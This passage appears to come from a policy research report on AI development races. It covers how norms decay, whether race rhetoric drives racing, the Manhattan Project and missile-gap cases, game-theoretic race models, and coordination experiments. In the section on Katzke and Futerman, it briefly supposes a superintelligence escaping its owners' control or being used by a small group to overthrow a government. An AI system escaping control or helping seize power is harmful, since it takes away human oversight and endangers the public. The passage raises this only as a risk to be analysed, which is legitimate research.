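Pierson's point about selective information also applies to governments that see each other as enemies, whose interpretations can entrench the conflict. If Beijing proposes a joint safety standard, American officials who already believe that China is racing may see an attempt to slow America down. If Beijing proposes nothing, they may see proof that it does not care about safety, so neither outcome would change their minds. A cooperative precedent is easier to overturn, because one serious, public breach may be enough.

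### How norms decay

A norm can weaken when nobody punishes those who break it. In the 1930s, most naval powers accepted that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first getting its crew to safety. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not count this towards his sentence because the British and Americans had done much the same.

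Exceptions in early agreements can also shape later behaviour. The 1946 whaling convention lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for research. After a moratorium on commercial whaling began in the 1980s, Japan hunted under such permits for about thirty years, including after the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme was not for scientific research.

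Exceptions are not always harmful. Many states joined the 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare while reserving the right to retaliate, and the main armies in Europe still did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. The important difference from whaling is who decides when the exception applies. An enemy gas attack is fairly easy to recognise, whereas each whaling government decided for itself whether its whaling counted as research. Company safety frameworks that let a developer relax its rules if a rival seems reckless are closer to the whaling case, unless someone else judges whether the rival is reckless.

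People who want to destroy a norm may look for an occasion when breaking it seems harmless. According to Schelling, the historian and former White House adviser McGeorge Bundy suggested that Dulles discussed using atomic bombs to rescue the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly to make such weapons acceptable elsewhere. This helps explain why supporters of the nuclear taboo opposed even peaceful explosions. In the 1970s, American arms control and energy experts unanimously dismissed a proposal to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, because they did not want people to get used to nuclear explosions.

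Norms may also change when new people take charge or when the same people face new circumstances. Dulles wanted to end the nuclear taboo, but Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, worked to strengthen it by building up conventional forces. The landmine norm has weakened, although it once spread quickly. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. In AI, a new company could reach the frontier without making any of the promises that bind the older ones.

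Nobody knows how well a broken norm can recover. Schelling asked whether Nixon would have respected a tradition of nuclear non-use if Truman had already broken it in Korea. He thought using nuclear weapons in Korea might have horrified people as Hiroshima did and strengthened the taboo, or shown that the weapons were useful. An early breach of an AI norm could likewise strengthen or destroy the norm, depending on whether others see the result as a warning or as evidence of an advantage.

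### Does talk of a race cause one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race, of running one, and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone could discourage careful discussion of safety and could start a real race. They supported this with historical parallels but did not measure the effect.

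Talk of a race fulfils itself only if several things happen in order. Executives or officials say that a rival is racing and that the winner will gain lasting power. Their government believes them and responds by spending more, restricting the rival or removing safety rules. The rival notices, concludes that it is in danger and speeds up. The first government then takes this as proof that the original statement was correct. Even if one of these steps fails, the talk may still be harmful.

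In terms of the earlier payoff tables, talk of a race can do damage in two ways. The claim that "they will never slow down" makes cooperation look less likely, which can lead the parties in a stag hunt to race. The claim that "whoever is first will dominate the world" makes racing alone look more valuable. Parties who believe this may treat a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance no longer works.

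The first two steps are well documented. Werner quotes Altman, who called for large public investments in AI infrastructure while warning that China would use a lead in AI to spy on people and build cyberweapons. She thinks hostility to China was almost the only argument that could win support from both American parties for such spending. Scott notes that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the AI Race* and lists more than 90 federal actions. None of this proves that the talk caused the policy, because a government that already wanted to compete would also choose that title.

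The evidence on China's response is weaker. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American claims of such an effort could help bring it about. If he is right about the evidence, the claims came before the effort they described and had not yet led China to race, at least for superintelligence.

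*Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, the Bennett School of Public Policy's June 2026 collection of essays, defends a more moderate view. Project director Verity Harding accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI but thinks that calling this an arms race is counterproductive. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues in the collection that domestic pressure can trap states in competitions as much as real strategic need can. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Harding says that leaders who see a life-or-death race with no known finish line will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

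Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in 2022 that policymakers should distrust claims of new arms races because the United States had been badly wrong about earlier ones. Two of these cases, the race with Germany for the atomic bomb and the missile gap, show different ways a mistaken belief can have lasting effects.

### The atomic bomb after Germany fell behind

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines.

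In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. That month, the physicist Werner Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who came to believe that a bomb would take too long to build to affect the war. Germany continued with modest research on reactors. The Americans did not know this, and their project grew until it employed about 125,000 people.

The Allied intelligence mission Alsos followed the armies into Europe to find out how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos at the end of the year after hearing that Germany had given up, and is the only scientist known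 to have left for that reason.

Everyone else carried on, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender. Money and reputation were probably among the reasons the work continued. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and would face a relentless investigation if it failed. Stopping would have embarrassed the people who had approved it, as one would expect from Pierson's account.

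Inertia was only part of the reason the project continued. Fear of Germany had started it, but by the time that fear disappeared, its leaders had other uses for it. The United States was still fighting Japan. Before the discovery in Strasbourg, a committee that supervised the project had discussed a Japanese fleet as a possible target in May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. Few of the scientists knew what Alsos had found, so most had no opportunity to reconsider.

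Germany did not speed up in response to the Manhattan Project, so the race with Germany was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Soviet Union did respond. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme after Hiroshima.

### The missile gap

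In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. A panel headed by H. Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower in November that Soviet missiles might threaten nearly all American bombers by 1959. Newspapers soon reported the panel's secret findings. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962.

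The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Photographs from U-2 spy planes made Eisenhower doubt that a gap existed, but the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he would not reveal what the photographs showed. Senator John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign.

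Satellite photographs helped American intelligence reduce its estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States was far ahead, with dozens of intercontinental missiles on land and 80 shorter-range missiles on submarines.

Correcting the false estimate did not remove the expectations it had created, and the American programme kept growing. In March 1961, Kennedy had asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The journalist David Halberstam later recounted an argument in which White House aides said that 450 Minuteman missiles would be as useful as the 950 McNamara wanted. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress. The United States eventually deployed 1,000.

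The Soviet Union then began to catch up. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to offset the American advantage. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054, so the gap Americans had feared appeared about ten years late. The American build-up was probably one cause, though Soviet leaders also wanted to protect Cuba and resented having to back down there.

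This case fits the self-fulfilling account better than the atomic bomb does, because a false belief led to a real build-up and the other side responded. But Khrushchev helped create that belief by exaggerating Soviet strength. Similarly, Chinese companies and officials who overstate their progress in AI may strengthen the American case for racing.

### If the rivalry is real anyway

Defenders of race language reply that it only describes what is happening. The United States and China distrust each other for reasons that have little to do with AI, including Taiwan and trade, and both expect AI to be militarily useful. In 2017 China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and much of the American talk of a race came later and cited that plan. If the rivalry causes both the talk and the spending, changing the words would achieve little and might leave a country unprepared.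 Werner herself accepts that companies could reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed and the United States were falling behind.

This reply is more persuasive about competition in general than about a race in which the parties neglect safety. Two governments can distrust each other and still disagree with their own advisers about whether the winner will take everything. The belief that it will is the part of race language most likely to change what governments do, but it is a prediction about the technology, and no one can confirm it from the history of Taiwan.

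The order of events could help distinguish between the two views. If talk causes racing, Chinese spending or deployment should speed up after prominent American statements, even when American capabilities and export controls have not changed. If talk only describes the rivalry, new chip controls and new models should predict the Chinese response, and taking speeches into account should not improve the prediction. Governments tend to make speeches and impose controls at about the same time, so researchers would need to study individual decisions carefully. Records of what officials said in private would be better evidence, though historians may have to wait decades for them.

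Researchers could also compare AI with other technologies over which the two countries compete, such as quantum computing. If language matters, governments would be expected to accept more risk in the fields where race talk is most common, after allowing for differences in military value. In experiments with small stakes, renaming a game has changed how often people cooperate. Researchers might learn most from cases where good evidence publicly shows that a rival is much further behind, or much less determined, than officials had claimed. If officials were only describing the rival, their policy should change with the evidence, but American missile policy changed little after such a correction in 1961.

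## Formal models of races and when history decides their outcome

Early statements and decisions can determine whether AI developers and states race or cooperate only if both outcomes are possible. Formal models show when they are. If a model has only one equilibrium, the conditions alone determine the outcome, but if it has several, the outcome also depends on history and expectations.

### A race with a single equilibrium

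*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

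In one model of an AI race, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the winner, and skimping on safety gains little. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking more risk.

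Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own victory has an expected value of *s* and a rival's has an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*, and the team gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n*, because a disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). This is the equilibrium unless µ is at least *en*, in which case every team chooses complete safety.

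When µ and the enmity *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving *e* lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and µ equal to 2, the formulas give no risk when no team knows any capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when each team knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut its precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

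These results do not depend on history. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until all of them reach the equilibrium. A careful start would delay the danger but not prevent it. Making the race safer requires changing its conditions, for instance by merging projects, building trust, or favouring kinds of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. The change also has to last. If a merger reduced five teams to two and later broke up, the risk in the first example would fall to 50 per cent and then return to 80.

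The past could still matter indirectly, since old conflicts may be why enmity is high. Armstrong and colleagues also solve for one equilibrium in each case without proving that it is the only one.

### Playing the same game every year

The earlier prisoner's dilemma also has a single equilibrium when the developers play it once. Now suppose they play it every year. As before, each gets 3 when both are careful and 1 when both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and its careful rival gets 0. Each developer values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year, where δ reflects its patience and the chance that the game will continue.

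The developers could each follow a grim trigger strategy, being careful until the other races and then racing forever. If both follow it, each receives 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that races first gets 5 that year and 1 a year after that, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Being careful is at least as good as racing first when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2.

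Permanent racing remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the developers are. If B races every year, A gets 1 a year by racing and 0 by being careful. The conditions now permit two very different outcomes, as in the stag hunt.

With δ at 0.8, two developers that follow the grim trigger get 15 each, and two permanent racers get 5 each. If one races and the other follows the trigger, the racer gets 9 and the other gets 4. A therefore does better with the trigger if it thinks the chance that B is also following it is more than one in seven. With δ at 0.6, that chance must be more than one in two. The required chance falls as developers become more patient, but it stays above zero.

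Temporary policies can have lasting effects in this game. Suppose a government fines developers 3 for each year they race. A lone racer then gets 2 instead of 5, so being careful is better whatever the rival does. If the developers treat each year as a separate game, racing returns as soon as the fine ends. If they take the past into account, years of seeing each other take care may have given them enough confidence to stay careful, and their record of care would then help select the equilibrium.

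### Following the crowd

Lock-in can happen without threats or promises. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which people arrive in random order and choose, one at a time, between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it.

Suppose each person values their favourite technology at 10 and the alternative at 5, and adds 1 to each for every earlier user it has. While neither technology leads by more than 5 users, everyone chooses their favourite, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival. But if A has 21 users and B has 15, a person who prefers B gets 26 from A and only 25 from B. Everyone chooses A from then on, and on average one technology locks in this way after 36 people have chosen.

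Technologies A and B start with equal chances of winning, but persuading the first three people to choose A raises its chance to 75 per cent. Persuasion becomes expensive after lock-in. When A leads by 6, a payment of 1 makes a person who prefers B indifferent between the two, but when A leads by 100, the payment must be 95. If earlier users added no value to a technology, people would always choose their favourite, and each technology would end up with about half of them, whatever the order of arrival.

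Arthur's model fits the choice of a safety test, because a developer gains when others use the same test. It is a weaker fit for the decision to race, because a developer that races may gain most when nobody else does.

Evolutionary models also leave out strategic calculation. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, modelled developers who follow safety precautions or skip them to work faster, and who tend to copy whoever is more successful. A simplified version with a very large prize shows how history matters. Developers meet in pairs. Two safe ones share the prize, while an unsafe one works *s* times as fast and beats a safe one, but loses everything if it causes a disaster. If *q* is an unsafe developer's chance of avoiding a disaster and *x* is the fraction of developers that are safe, safe developers average *x*/2 and unsafe ones *qs*(1 + *x*)/2.

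If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have an 80 per cent chance of disaster, safe developers do better only when they already make up more than about 43 per cent of the total. If their share starts above that, others copy them until everyone is safe, and if it starts below, everyone ends up unsafe. If the chance of disaster is less than two-thirds, unsafe developers do better in any mixture, so the starting share doesn't matter.

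These figures depend on disasters harming only the developer that causes them. Stafford and Trager (2022) object in *The IAEA Solution* that this approach relies on natural selection to eliminate unsafe developers and does not model their strategic choices. If a disaster harmed everyone, safe developers would suffer as well, and selection would favor them less.

Han has since criticised this kind of work himself. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write that existing formal models concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races. They point out that open and proprietary AI models can coexist by serving different uses, and that laboratories could share safety tests or extraordinary profits. They also object that the formal models leave out users, whose trust may speed up or slow the adoption of risky systems. The review proposes questions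 for new models but does not answer them, so its claim that small changes in regulation may have large, path-dependent effects is still a hypothesis.

### When winning is dangerous too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argued that, if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner. Rivals would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's army could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

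Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets nothing, as their argument requires, the calculation used earlier for the stag hunt applies. A state then does better by holding back as long as the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. They therefore think that cooperation could survive verification that is far from perfect.

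This result depends on the low payoff from racing alone. If a lone racer got 9, a state would need a one-in-two chance that the other would hold back before it did so itself. If a lone racer got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government might well value racing alone that highly if it thought its engineers could control the system and its institutions could survive it.

Another of their examples shows why a state may build superintelligence despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. If it considers these outcomes equally bad and wants only to avoid them, it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. Verification could do this by changing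 what the United States expects China to do, even if superintelligence became no safer.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) makes the cost of losing control a variable. Two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions, with a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its victory causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. State *i*, facing state *j*, expects

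P(win) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*].

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, on who races, and on technological uncertainty σ. When σ is small, racing gives a state a larger advantage over a rival that pauses. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these ranges of *C*:

| *W* | σ | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pausing is stable |
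|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | never | up to 2.0 | above 2.0 |

Conditions decide the outcome at either end of each range, but in the middle the outcome depends on trust. Persuading governments that a catastrophe would be worse could move them from one column to the next.

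A clear lead in capability can change the result by making restraint easier for the leader and harder for the follower. Suppose σ is 0.1, *W* is 1, *C* is 2, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the follower races because cutting safety is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

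The model is too favourable to a moratorium because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize without risk. If a moratorium meant that nobody got superintelligence, pausing would be worth less. With full winner's advantage, σ at 0.1 and a lone racer's chances unchanged, mutual pausing would then be stable only if *C* were above 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the table.

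Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the harm that losing control would cause more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure how any government weighs a catastrophe against winning the race. A government could fund a safety institute and still have a value of *C* below 1.6.

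### Slowing down to the speed of safety

In most of these models the players make one choice, or the same choice again and again, so nothing accumulates. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms build up capability and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability stays at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk generally grows with the gap.

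Before a disaster, firm *i* earns exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always advances at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a leader that is not too far above the safety level waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance at speed *g*.

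They summarise the danger of racing with a single number λ, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety level exactly as valuable as it is under the true, changing risk. There are two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
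- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every moment is not.

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than this, both firms prefer a race. The upper threshold is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. It is higher because the rival's progress reduces the pacing firm's profit, and the pacing firm makes no progress to offset the loss. If the danger falls between the two thresholds, both firms would rather pace together than race, but neither will pace alone.

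In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, mutual pacing from the safety level is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and mutual racing about 0.34, so both firms would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and resumes racing once the rival catches up, it gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a small loss but enough to keep the race going.

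Early racing can also remove the option of pausing. A leader following the pacing plan pauses when capability is only slightly above safety, but races forever when capability is far above it, because waiting would sacrifice too much profit and involve too much risk along the way. Two pairs of firms with the same preferences could therefore behave differently because one pair had raced for longer before trying to stop. Good expectations would not be enough to make that pair pause, because its capability would already be too far above safety.

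Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but does not ensure that firms will pace. When risk rises in proportion to how far capabilities exceed the level that safety research has made safe, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as a racing firm's capabilities. More safety research would then make a better outcome possible, but firms would still have to coordinate to reach it.

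### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager's 2022 draft concerns a leading state and a laggard, both of which want "transformative AI", meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. In each period a state can invest in research, which may produce a useful discovery, an accident that harms both states, or the breakthrough. Each unit of knowledge produces a benefit α, which the leader keeps if only it has that knowledge and splits equally with the laggard if both have it. Sharing one unit therefore reduces the leader's benefit by α/2 in every later period and gives that amount to the laggard.

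If the states ignore each other's past conduct, they race, unless the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up. If they respond to past conduct, they can make a bargain in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to behaving as they would have without it. The leader benefits because it will reach the breakthrough first and there will be fewer accidents. The laggard gets new knowledge without paying for research.

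The bargain sometimes works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". In a numerical example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stop. With a gap of three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would stop sharing. Two states could therefore miss their chance by negotiating too early or too late.

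Higher stakes can make this bargain easier, whereas enmity has the opposite effect in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader no longer has enough reason to share at any gap, because the laggard's threat to race is useful only if the leader fears losing.

Paying the laggard to stop does not always work as a substitute for sharing knowledge with it. Once the laggard stops, the gap grows until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing remains credible. But the bargain doesn't stop the leader, which continues until it achieves the breakthrough. It reduces the number of competitors and the accidents along the way, but offers little to someone worried about the breakthrough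 itself.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Most of these models assume that the players agree about the danger. If they disagree, they may be playing different games, as described earlier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equal capability, full winner's advantage and σ at 0.1, two states can pause together if both value *C* at 5, but both race if one values it at only 1.

The value of second place matters just as much. The table shows that when second place is worth 0.7, mutual pausing is stable even if a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. If governments instead believe that the winner takes everything, mutual pausing is no longer stable when a catastrophe is only that bad.

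Observing a rival can increase or reduce the danger, depending on whether the players can respond. Armstrong and colleagues give each team one decision, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages a team to take risks. When players meet repeatedly, observation also lets them detect and punish a breach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a breach that stays hidden for two years gives the defector a payoff of 5 twice, so the grim trigger sustains cooperation only if δ is at least 0.71 instead of 0.5.

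Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect when a firm's new models stay secret until release. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the safety level, and the other numbers are as in their example, firms can sustain pacing as long as the delay before a rival can react is no more than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a firm racing against a stationary rival can multiply its profit by about 3.4. With a longer delay, racing secretly is more profitable than pacing because the firm builds a lasting lead before its rival can react. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models would shorten the delay. But if λ is below the lower threshold, even immediate reporting would not make pacing worthwhile.

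Finally, the threat of future racing does not deter developers if the game has a known last round. Both would race in the final year because neither could be punished afterwards. Knowing this, they would also race in the year before, and in every earlier year by the same reasoning. Cooperation can survive if the end is uncertain. Suppose a developer values next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees a 30 per cent annual chance that someone will win for good and make later conduct irrelevant. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is enough to sustain care. If that chance is 50 per cent, δ falls to 0.45 and cooperation fails. People who expect a decisive breakthrough very soon therefore have a reason to doubt promises that they might otherwise trust.

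Nobody has measured Armstrong and colleagues' enmity, Roussel and colleagues' *C* or Fudenberg and Koh's λ, the quantities on which these results depend, so a government cannot use the models to tell whether racing is its only stable choice. The models also treat each state or company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration facing an election every four years may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

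Even with perfect measurements, a model with two equilibria would not predict which one occurs, because that depends on the players' expectations, which the model does not determine. It also would not usually explain how to get from one equilibrium to the other. If both firms are racing and each loses by slowing down first, they still need a way to begin pacing, even if mutual pacing is also stable. They might move together through an agreement, or a regulator might change the payoffs for long enough to build trust. Researchers would have to study behaviour, not just solve the equations, to learn whether real people would then stay with the better outcome.

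## Experiments and role-play: does early behaviour persist?

Unlike historians, experimenters can rerun the same situation many times. One recent experiment put volunteers in a simplified AI race, while older experiments studied individual mechanisms under tighter control.

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants at random and asked each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both companies chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw what the other had done. A safe choice moved a company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half.

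In each round, each company earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 points if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 points and the safe one earned 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, giving an expected length of nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest then received 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

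A winner that had made only unsafe choices had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all its earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner that had made unsafe choices half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk, and one company's accident did not harm the other.

The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

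| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between these two plans is a stag hunt. At 60 per cent, always being safe is the better plan only if the rival is at least 68 per cent likely to do the same, but at 90 per cent the rival needs to be only 3 per cent likely to do so.

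Participants could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which made it tempting to edge ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who made one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival would win by half a step and face only a 10 per cent risk. That player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that, after the first round, participants chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting any data, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would be safer at the higher risk. In the second planned test, participants' taste for risk, measured by the gambles they had picked in an earlier task, did not predict how often they were unsafe.

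The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results. Its participants acted unsafely 64 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. However, they took part in later months, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the level of risk no longer had a significant effect.

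The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned tests had failed. The clearest finding is that people copied their opponents. The odds that a participant would make an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. For example, if the chance were 45 per cent after a safe choice, it would be about 66 per cent after an unsafe one.

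Early behaviour had a weaker association with later behaviour. Players who acted unsafely in the first round had about 34 per cent higher odds of doing so in later rounds. The figure fell to about 24 per cent, and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when the analysis included the previous round's choices and the players' positions.

The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, those who were behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe one, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When a participant had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates instead suggested that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another.

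Even the copying is less certain than it looks. Some pairs may have contained two people inclined to take risks, whose choices would match without either responding to the other. The preregistered analysis removes much of this problem by giving each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, the effect of the opponent's last choice was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal. To find out whether an early unsafe choice changes what follows, an experimenter would have to control the early choices, for example by having some participants play against a computer that starts safe and others against one that starts unsafe.

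### When one careless person is enough

If an AI accident could harm everyone, safety may depend on the least careful developer. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a game with this structure in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds, each choosing an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

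Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least 50 per cent. A single partner must therefore be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7, while each of 14 others deciding independently must be at least 95 per cent likely to do so.

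*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31 per cent of the students chose an effort of 7 in the first round and only 2 per cent chose 1. Within four rounds, the lowest effort in each of the seven groups had fallen to 1, where it stayed. Students who later played with one fixed partner did much better, with 12 of 14 pairs reaching 7. This suggests that an understanding between two governments is more likely to succeed than one that needs fifteen developers to trust each other.

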